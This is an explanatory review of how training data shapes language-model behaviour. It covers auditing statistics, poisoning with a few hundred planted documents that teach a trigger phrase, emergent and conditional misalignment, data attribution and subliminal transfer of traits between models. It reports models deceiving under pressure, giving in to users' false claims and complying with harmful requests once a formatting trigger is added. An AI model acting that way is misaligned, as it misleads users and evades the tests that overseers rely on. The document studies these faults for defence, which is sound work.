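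After identical post-training, the model trained throughout on stories about misbehaving AI scored 21%, better than both the unfiltered model and the filtered one. It also did better with three other sets of instructions and on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. Yet the two models trained on such stories only late ended up worse than the unfiltered model, even though they saw roughly a tenth as many stories as the model trained on them throughout. Perhaps post-training can use a concept learned from early examples but has to undo a recent habit learned from late ones. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

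The added stories about good conduct lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points. Their effect lasted through further training on harmless tasks, but they did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Long fictional stories with kind AI characters worked much less well than documents about specific choices.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, most of which had documents written to match them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests whether the effect extends further. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models, on 230,000 documents of each kind in separate runs. After reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, the documents still shifted answers to the multiple-choice questions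 in the expected directions, but by less.

In more realistic chats, the two kinds of document usually had similar effects, and both runs did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a consistent difference. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misconduct, whether or not the AI in the story gives in to it, may make the subject more salient and help the model learn good conduct later. This explanation fits the argument for showing bad examples, but the results also suggest that Tice and colleagues' 9% is weak evidence of how a larger model would behave at work.

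A few bad examples in later training can also cancel the effect of added documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about AI dispatchers who choose ships' crews by a charter of fair rules, regardless of price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

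### Which option suits which text

It is best to remove dangerous facts that a model doesn't need, such as technical details of weapons, from the training data. The model can learn to refuse questions about the subject without seeing them.

Rewriting suits harmful pages that contain something worth knowing, like the lynching postcard, as long as somebody checks that the new version keeps the facts. The worst pages may contain little worth keeping, but they can still supply the requests for refusal dialogues. Warning markers are a useful addition when the developer controls how the model generates text, but they are a weak safeguard if anyone can download the model.

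The evidence favours keeping training text about AI systems that misbehave and adding documents in which an AI faces the same temptation and explains why it resists. Once those documents were present, filtering out the misbehaviour text brought little further benefit. Developers can also add texts that discuss the norms themselves, as *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did before fine-tuning.

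Developers should be much stricter with the answers a model learns to imitate in fine-tuning than with its pretraining data, because a few bad answers can undo earlier work and little training follows to correct them. They should leave out a chat in which an assistant praises a failing business plan, but they can probably keep a newspaper article about flattering chatbots in the pretraining data. The evidence for keeping such articles comes from experiments on toxicity and on AI systems that seek power or deceive people, so developers would still need to test whether it holds for flattery.

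## Why checks miss rare errors, and when those errors matter

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 2 million conversations. In 200 of them, a user says that two drugs are safe to take together, which is false, and the assistant agrees. That is one conversation in 10,000, so somebody who reads a few thousand conversations will probably see none of the 200. But if no other training text mentions the combination, all of the model's training examples about it are wrong.

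### Rare overall and rare within a subject

An error's overall rate is its share of all training examples, here 0.01%. Its rate within a subject is its share of the examples on that subject, here 100%. Adding 1,800 conversations in which the assistant warns about the two drugs would leave the overall rate almost unchanged but cut the rate within the subject to 10%.

A random sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate. To estimate the rate within a subject, a developer has to think of the subject, decide how broadly to define it and find the examples that belong to it. The 200 conversations might be 1% of those about medicine and 20% of those about drug interactions. Earlier training also affects how much the errors matter. If the pretraining data included accurate leaflets about the two drugs, those leaflets contradict the 200 conversations, but fine-tuning comes later and may override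 what the model learned from them.

### What a random check can find

If a share p of the examples is bad and an auditor reads n examples at random, the chance of finding at least one bad example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 and n = 3,000, this is 26%, so about three audits in four would find nothing.

An audit that finds no bad conversations therefore proves little. If 0.1% of the conversations were bad, a sample of 3,000 would contain no bad ones only about 5% of the time, so if the audit finds none, the rate is probably below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 2 million conversations is 2,000, ten times as many bad ones as the example contains. As a rule of thumb, if n sampled conversations are all clean, the rate is unlikely to be above 3/n.

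| Conversations read | Chance of finding one of the 200 | Bad conversations that could remain if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | up to 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 26% | up to 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | up to 200 |

Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take one person more than six months of full-time work. The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices the false claim about the drugs only half the time has a 14% chance of catching it in 3,000 conversations. If the auditor finds exactly one bad conversation, the total number of bad conversations could still plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 3,700.

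### Choosing which examples to read

An auditor can improve these odds by using stratified or classifier-guided sampling instead of reading at random. Stratified sampling divides the data into groups, for example by subject, and draws some examples from each. In classifier-guided sampling, a model scores every example for risk, and the auditor is more likely to select examples with higher scores.

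The table compares these methods for an audit of 3,000 conversations. It assumes there are 100 subjects with 20,000 conversations each, and that all 200 bad conversations are in medicine.

| Method | Chance of finding a bad conversation |
|---|---|
| Random | 26% |
| Stratified, 30 from each subject | 26% |
| Stratified, 300 from medicine and the rest from elsewhere | 95% |
| Guided, bad conversations 50 times as likely to be drawn as others | over 99.9% |
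| Guided, bad conversations a tenth as likely to be drawn as others | 3% |

The improvement comes from reading more of the medical data, which the developer has to decide to do in advance. An error in a subject nobody thought to worry about then gets less attention than it would in a random sample. Dividing the data into equal groups and reading equally from each doesn't produce this improvement.

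Guided sampling works very well only if the classifier rates the bad conversations as risky. A classifier trained on abuse and spam may well rate a polite, fluent conversation about two drugs as safer than average, and guided sampling would then be much less likely to select it than random sampling.

Pinterest uses guided sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the weight of each item as

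weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵍ + ε)

The exponents v and g set how much views and risk scores count. With both at zero, every item is equally likely to be drawn. The small constant ε gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. To keep the estimate unbiased, items that were more likely to be drawn count for less, as the Beam team's oversampled pages did. A developer auditing training data could replace views with the number of times each example appears in training.

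A language model labels the selected items, and low base rates cause the same problem for it as for filters. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its detections are false. So when the estimate jumps, the Pinterest team reruns the labeller and sends the detections that affect the estimate most to human experts.

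Each method can miss errors that another would find, so it makes sense to divide the reading among them. Guided draws and extra reading in high-stakes subjects cover the dangers a developer can anticipate, while random draws give some chance of finding the ones the developer didn't anticipate.

### When errors wash out

Developers may hope that a few missed errors will disappear among the good examples. This is a reasonable hope for scattered errors.

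Intel researchers Khan and Misri (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They used a small model that reads a message and picks an answer from a list, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 labelled examples and then replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. With 10% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. With 20% wrong, it fell by 3.4 points.

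Consistent errors did more damage. When the 20% of wrong labels always replaced a given answer with the same alternative, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. That alternative was also the one the model was already most likely to confuse with that answer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of consistency from that of plausibility. Each figure also comes from a single run.

In a related experiment on contradictory training data, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when the wrong solutions all followed one false rule. Larger models,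 with up to 3 billion parameters, also showed no clear preference when the errors followed that rule. Models did show some preference for the correct solution over one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

Scattered errors also split the probability of a wrong answer among many alternatives, so the correct answer can be the most probable one even with less than half of the total. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solutions, those trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule.

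Neither result means that models generally prefer the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. The 60% and 80% are error rates within a single subject. By this reasoning, 200 wrong conversations about two drugs should have little effect among 1,800 correct ones about the same drugs, but if they were the only conversations about those drugs, nothing in the data would counteract them.

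### A scanning error that nothing contradicted

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is one such error from real training data. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s, printed in columns. Scanning software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in some Iranian papers, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

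The team gave models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Because the prompts came from the papers, the test does not show how often the models would use the phrase elsewhere. But the phrase must have been extremely rare in the training data, and until researchers noticed it, nobody had reason to write that the technique did not exist.

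Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter could now remove the phrase, but would also remove articles explaining the mistake, which are the text most likely to correct it.

### The number of bad documents and the size of the model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were no safer from a fixed number of bad documents, even though they had trained on more data, which dilutes those documents. The researchers planted documents meant to teach models an unwanted response to a particular phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were, for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

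In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In an experiment on a third type of unwanted behaviour, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

The result makes sense if the rate of bad documents within a subject matters more than the overall rate. The clean text presumably contained nothing about the phrase, so adding more of it would lower the overall rate without contradicting the bad documents. But 250 is not a general threshold. Many accurate pages would contradict a false claim about a popular medicine, and a different behaviour might take more or fewer examples to teach. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which measured how much corrupted data harmed the prediction of clean text, found that models' sensitivity depended on their size and on how far training had progressed.

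A random audit would be very unlikely to find any of so few documents. If the largest model's 260 billion training tokens came in documents of about 1,000 tokens each, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have only about a 0.3% chance of including one of the 250.

Larger models may also learn rare patterns that smaller ones don't. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks, one of which was putting arbitrary tokens in a hidden order. They varied the frequency from about a thousand examples per batch (the texts used in one training update) to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could perform them on new examples.

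The team's explanation is that common patterns compete with rare ones for a model's parameters. A small model learns a little from a rare example, but updates from common text overwrite this before the next one arrives. A larger model has room to represent the common patterns well, so common text causes weaker updates and what the model learns from rare examples can accumulate. In line with this, spacing the same number of examples further apart made a task harder to learn.

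Souly and colleagues' largest model learned from the planted documents as well as their smallest did, even though the documents were about 20 times as diluted in its training data. Together, these findings suggest that a developer who first tests a dataset on a small model could miss an error that only the full-sized model will learn. This remains an inference, because Huang and colleagues studied harmless tasks and did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters.

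### Narrow errors with broad effects

In the cases so far, the damage has stayed within the subject of the error. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's goblins were the same few words wherever they spread, but a model trained to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

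Most experiments on this use only bad examples, and a few hundred can be enough to misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, had at least as strong an effect. One pass through 1% of them had little effect.

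Good examples appear to protect a model against bad ones in the same dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, or 300 bad examples, the tests found no misalignment. But an internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active, so the bad examples had changed the model in a way that its answers did not reveal.

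Honesty tests have found effects at lower shares of bad data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary fine-tuning data and measured whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% from its level before fine-tuning for one model and by 8% for another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty when 1–5% of the data is bad.

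These results do not establish a safe threshold. On a second test in Hu and colleagues' study, one model was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after training on no bad data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. This looks more like noise than a steady trend. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested GPT-4o with 10% to 90% bad data in four fields, but they describe the effect of 10–25% bad data as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another.

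The share of bad examples is also a crude measure because some do more harm than others. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the bad career advice they estimated to be most influential, misalignment fell from 45% to 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A classifier that rates harmfulness only partly identified the influential examples, and removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. An auditor who fixes the worst-looking examples first may therefore leave much of the misalignment in place.

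### Faults that dilution hides

Mixing in good data can also hide misalignment from standard tests without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary test questions. It also behaved well when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

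The fish recipes made up a fifth of the data and were all poisonous, while the other recipes were all safe. The safe recipes could teach the model not to behave badly in general, but they didn't show it how to behave when fish came up.

The team found a similar effect when it mixed insecure code with good chat conversations. In standard tests, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With an instruction to format answers like code, 25.0% were misaligned. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered that rate only to 22.3%, and some misalignment remained even when insecure code was 5% of the data. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, rather than mixing them, reduced the rate with the formatting instruction to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

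*Persona Features* found no misalignment until 75% of the code was insecure, perhaps partly because its main tests did not imitate the format of the training data. A developer who finds a cluster of bad examples should therefore test the model on questions that resemble them, as well as on a standard set.

Even without such a trigger, a small share of bad data can cause faults too rare for ordinary testing to catch. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user who had had enough of their husband asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. The arithmetic for auditing training examples also applies to answers, so a tester who collected 3,000 answers would have only a 26% chance of seeing a harmful one.

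Goodfire made such answers easier to find by exaggerating what fine-tuning had changed. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, and the method combines the scores from before and after fine-tuning:

amplified score = after + α × (after − before)

With α at 0.3, about one answer in 30 was harmful. The method can also give an early warning. After 5% of a reinforcement learning run, another small model refused a harmful request all 50,000 times, but its amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied once in 100. Amplification makes bad answers more common, so it cannot measure how often users would see them. A tester would still need about 30,000 answers from the unamplified model to be 95% sure of seeing at least one that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

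## Tracing a behaviour back to the training examples behind it

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. It lets a developer start from a fault in the finished model and work backwards. If the model tells users that two dangerous drugs are safe to take together, the developer can look for the examples that taught it to say so. An auditor who instead reads through the training data for errors has to guess where they might be.

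### Remove, retrain and compare

The direct way to test whether suspected examples caused a behaviour is to remove them, retrain the model from the point before it saw them, and check whether the behaviour goes away. With preference pairs, the developer can swap the labels instead of deleting the pairs. In either case, the developer needs to compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of random examples, because having less data may weaken the behaviour on its own.

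In principle, a developer could measure each example's leave-one-out effect, which is how much the behaviour changes when the model is trained without that example. But a dataset of 378,000 examples would need 378,000 training runs, and the results could still mislead. If an assistant makes the same false claim in 200 conversations, removing any one of them leaves 199, so each has almost no effect alone even though together they cause the fault. Practical methods therefore give every example a score that takes little compute to calculate, and the developer retrains without the highest-scoring examples.

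*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces features that control emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination, but does not include retraining a model without those documents. The link is therefore a correlation, and a model that had never read the documents might still have the features.

### Influence estimates from gradients

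The oldest of the three main approaches estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It uses gradients. A model's loss on a text is high when the model gives the text a low probability, and the gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the behaviour, such as the answer that the two drugs are safe together.
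2. Compute the gradient for each training example.
3. Correct for curvature, meaning how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move.
4. Multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products.

As a formula, with H for the matrix that describes the curvature:

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

A high score means training on the example makes the answer more probable. Suppose a model has only two parameters, curvature makes no difference, and the answer's gradient is (3, 1). A training example with the gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. One with the gradient (−1, 2) scores −1, so it makes the answer slightly less probable.

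For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores find the right examples anyway. They trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical pattern, and used only questions that a model got right when trained with those sentences and wrong when trained without them. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both the city and the country. For grammar, the best results ranged from 30% to 86% across patterns. The lowest was for the pattern that requires "himself" rather than "herself" after "the boy",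 for which an ordinary keyword search was right every time. Some of the apparent misses may still have helped the model, since "the boy hurt his knee" is indirect evidence for "the boy hurt himself".

A norm is harder to trace than a fact because no single answer represents a habit such as flattery. Scores computed from one flattering answer tend to favour training examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. If v is that direction and a is the internal activity written as a list of numbers, then v · a measures how strongly the trait is active, and its gradient replaces the first gradient.

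They also show that several simplifications, including ignoring curvature, reduce this to v · a computed on the training example itself. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for standard influence estimates.

The team tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained model for "evil". Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, and the versions that need less compute often matched standard influence estimates. On a real post-training dataset, *Concept Influence* reports that the safest 5% of examples, chosen by the method that needs the least compute, taught a model to follow instructions as well as the full dataset did, with a much lower evil score. The lower score may come partly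 from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data.

### Matching internal activity: the OLMo 2 case

Most tests of data attribution use faults that researchers planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) describes one that arose naturally. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction. For example, it refused every time a user asked for a message spreading lies about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the user added a 50-word limit.

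Xiao and Aranguri looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity on the behaviour with its activity on the training pairs:

1. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that showed the fault clearly. The model from before DPO refused these with or without a formatting instruction, and the later model complied only with one.
2. They ran both models' answers through the earlier model and averaged its internal numbers over each answer. Subtracting the refusal's average from the harmful answer's gave a difference for each request, and the mean of the 150 differences gave a direction b for the behaviour.
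3. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's in the same way, which gave a direction d.
4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, b · d / (|b| |d|), which is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

As a check, Xiao and Aranguri pushed the earlier model's activity along b while it wrote. It started to comply with harmful requests, but only those with formatting instructions. The highest-ranked training pairs also looked like plausible causes. In one, where the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, the preferred answer was the poem and the rejected one was a refusal. The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO training.

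| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not noticeably harm mathematics or instruction following, while swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

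Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the pairs were systematically mislabelled, and the success of swapping is consistent with this. But swapping also turns 30,000 examples of compliance into examples of refusal, so it would probably work better than deletion even if each label had been right for its original purpose. GPT-4o had graded the answers against a rubric, and the answer with the highest grade was labelled as preferred. As with PKU-SafeRLHF, such a label can match the grades and still be wrong for teaching refusal. Confident learning might well miss errors this systematic.

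The ranking also does not show whether a refusal is justified. One of the pairs most opposed to the behaviour had a preferred answer that declined to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The results for the four source models also need careful interpretation, because each ranking method produced a different set of four.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that judged toxicity. Both alternatives did better when the team removed only a few pairs, but worse when it removed 30,000. These costs exclude retraining, the expensive part of the proof. Even for small models learning grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining.

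The method also needs examples of the behaviour to start from. Xiao and Aranguri found this one because many prompts in a public collection of chats had the same unusual format. They also grouped ordinary prompts and training pairs by similarity, without specifying a behaviour. This revealed a general increase in compliance with harmful requests, but they do not claim that it would have led them to the formatting instructions.

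### Inspecting preference data before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the data instead and predict what a model will learn from it. They look for features that are common in preferred answers and rare in rejected ones:

1. Run both answers in every pair through the model, and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in each.
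2. Group features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour.
3. Group pairs whose answers have similar content, ignoring which answer annotators preferred.
4. For each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset.
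5. Rank the results, keeping those that point the same way in both halves of the data.

Suppose praise for the user appears in 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected answers about speculative physics, but in 12% and 10% of those on other subjects. The score is (30 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 18 percentage points. Subtracting the gap on other subjects matters because preferred answers are often longer and so activate more features on every subject.

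A second version groups the pairs by their prompts. The team used both versions to make predictions from Dolci, the collection of about 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9), and the second version's accounted for 58%. Many prompt groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data, which makes their effects harder to predict. The team measured these changes on prompts from Dolci, so the figures are weaker evidence about situations unlike the training data.

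Some predictions concerned behaviour the developers would not have wanted. Preferred answers often complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and the trained model did become less safe. It also gave more links on sensitive subjects, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that almost all of these links were invented. General tests showed little change in sycophancy, but the model started praising users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics. Changing the data or the training only partly fixed the invented links and the praise.

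The inspection also found fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which nobody would have thought to test for. But a person still has to look through the groups and recognise that something is wrong. When the team planted references to goblins in 5% of the training data, about half of the model's answers on one set of tests mentioned goblins. The method found the cause, though a distinctive word is easy to find.

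Goodfire has an interest in showing that these methods work, because it is building them into Silico, its commercial platform for model developers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which owns the dataset, has published its own account of the project. It says the tracing was possible because it had released the individual pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipes (Ai2, 2026). Outsiders can't trace a commercial model's behaviour this way if its developer keeps these private.

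### When no small set of examples is to blame

Training on the same preference data gave Olmo 3 a fault that attribution could not locate. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a user object to models' correct answers to factual questions, sometimes with only "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Goodfire's general tests had missed this problem, probably because they measured a different kind of sycophancy.

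The team found no training pair in which an assistant abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Users made a factual correction in only 11 conversations. When exactly one of the two answers in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A person reading these pairs would conclude that they taught the model to correct its users.

Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but the trained model still gave in to users about as often. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without reducing it. The behaviour came mainly from the half of the data in which a large model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on that half with the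 labels reversed lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6%, but it would also teach that model to prefer the small model's worse answers.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble with supervised fine-tuning. They first checked their ranking methods on an easy case, a dataset with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

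| How they chose the examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| A classifier reading internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model judging the text | 97% | 0% |

They then studied seven habits that Olmo 3 showed after fine-tuning on ordinary data, including its tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples generally worked no better than removing random ones, except for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like the phrase about feelings, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use the phrase less often. Deleting all bold formatting from the training text also did not reduce the share of the model's answers that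 used bold.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits in midtraining, and that almost any fine-tuning could bring it out. In line with this, training only on coding problems produced six of the seven habits to some degree, all but refusal. If they are right, a developer who searches only the fine-tuning data is searching the wrong stage of training. But their experiment used about 1% of the fine-tuning data and updated only a small set of added parameters, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

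Attribution worked well for the financial advice and the OLMo 2 fault because many of the responsible examples plainly showed the bad behaviour. A tendency to give in to users can instead come from small differences across most of a dataset. The developer then has to change how it produces the data, for example by choosing answers from models that give in about equally often, as Blank and colleagues recommend.

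### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the suspected examples are answers that the model wrote during training. Each answer changes the model's parameters, which changes the later answers it writes and trains on. An accurate test of removing one answer therefore has to rerun all the training that followed it, including generating new answers.

Earlier work such as *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimated an example's effect within one round of training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, show that this can mislead. In a simulated moon landing, some actions that steadied the craft looked harmful over a short period but improved the final result. Their method follows an example's effect through later rounds. In two simulated walking tasks, its estimates correlated at about 0.2 with the results of retraining, higher than the older method's but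 still low. Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference to the estimates. Filtering training examples with the estimates also improved results in a test of making a language model less toxic.

Attribution that looks successful can often have another explanation. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* by applying a tool called BehaviorTrace to a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model first learned from ten examples to answer "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some early answers containing the word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random answers had no effect.

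Gradient methods picked out rewarded answers at over four times the rate expected by chance. Ranking answers by gradient size alone also did so, although it used no information about the behaviour, and it matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. The model learns from a group of answers only when their rewards differ, and the bonus made them differ, which produced larger gradients. The methods had therefore identified when the model was learning, but not which answers had taught it the word. Among the steps that changed the model, the methods performed no better than chance, partly because they gave every answer in a step the same score.

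Nautiyal then scored answers individually. By that point, 82–93% of the answers contained the word, so those without it were unusual. Ranking answers by the probability the model assigned them identified the word at least as well as gradients did. After a correction for this, one method ranked an answer with the word above one without it 62% of the time. On a fresh set of answers from the same model, it did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Nautiyal recommends repeating both the training and the sampling, and comparing every method with gradient size alone.

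Gradients for the nonsense word "QZXBT" alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so scoring individual words or passages may work better than scoring whole answers. But a text search would also have found the word, and Nautiyal leaves open whether the approach would work for sycophancy, which can be spread across a whole answer.

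## Data that looks clean and still teaches a fault

Reading samples, filtering and data attribution all rely on the assumption that if training data gives a model a fault, someone who looked at the right examples could see the fault in them. The Olmo 3 preference pairs already cast doubt on this assumption, because none of them showed an assistant giving in to a user. Two experiments challenge it more directly. A model acquired a liking for owls from lists of numbers, and another model, trained only on honest answers, started to cheat more often.

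### Owls in lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. They call this distillation, and they usually filter the teacher's output first. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether filtering is enough to keep a teacher's traits out of the student:

1. They instructed a model to love owls and used it as the teacher.
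2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked this student about its favourite animal.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Something in this teacher's numbers must have caused the preference for owls, because training on numbers alone does not produce it. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to it.

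They found the same effect with code and with worked reasoning for mathematics problems, and teachers passed on misalignment as well as harmless preferences. Students became misaligned after training on number lists from a misaligned teacher, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher that had learned to write insecure code solved mathematics problems. The team kept only correct solutions whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment, and the student still became misaligned. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

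### Ruling out a leaky filter

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed some hint about owls, which would be the obvious explanation. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it picked up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found the trait. That is only moderate evidence against a missed hint, because a hint could be too faint for all three to detect.

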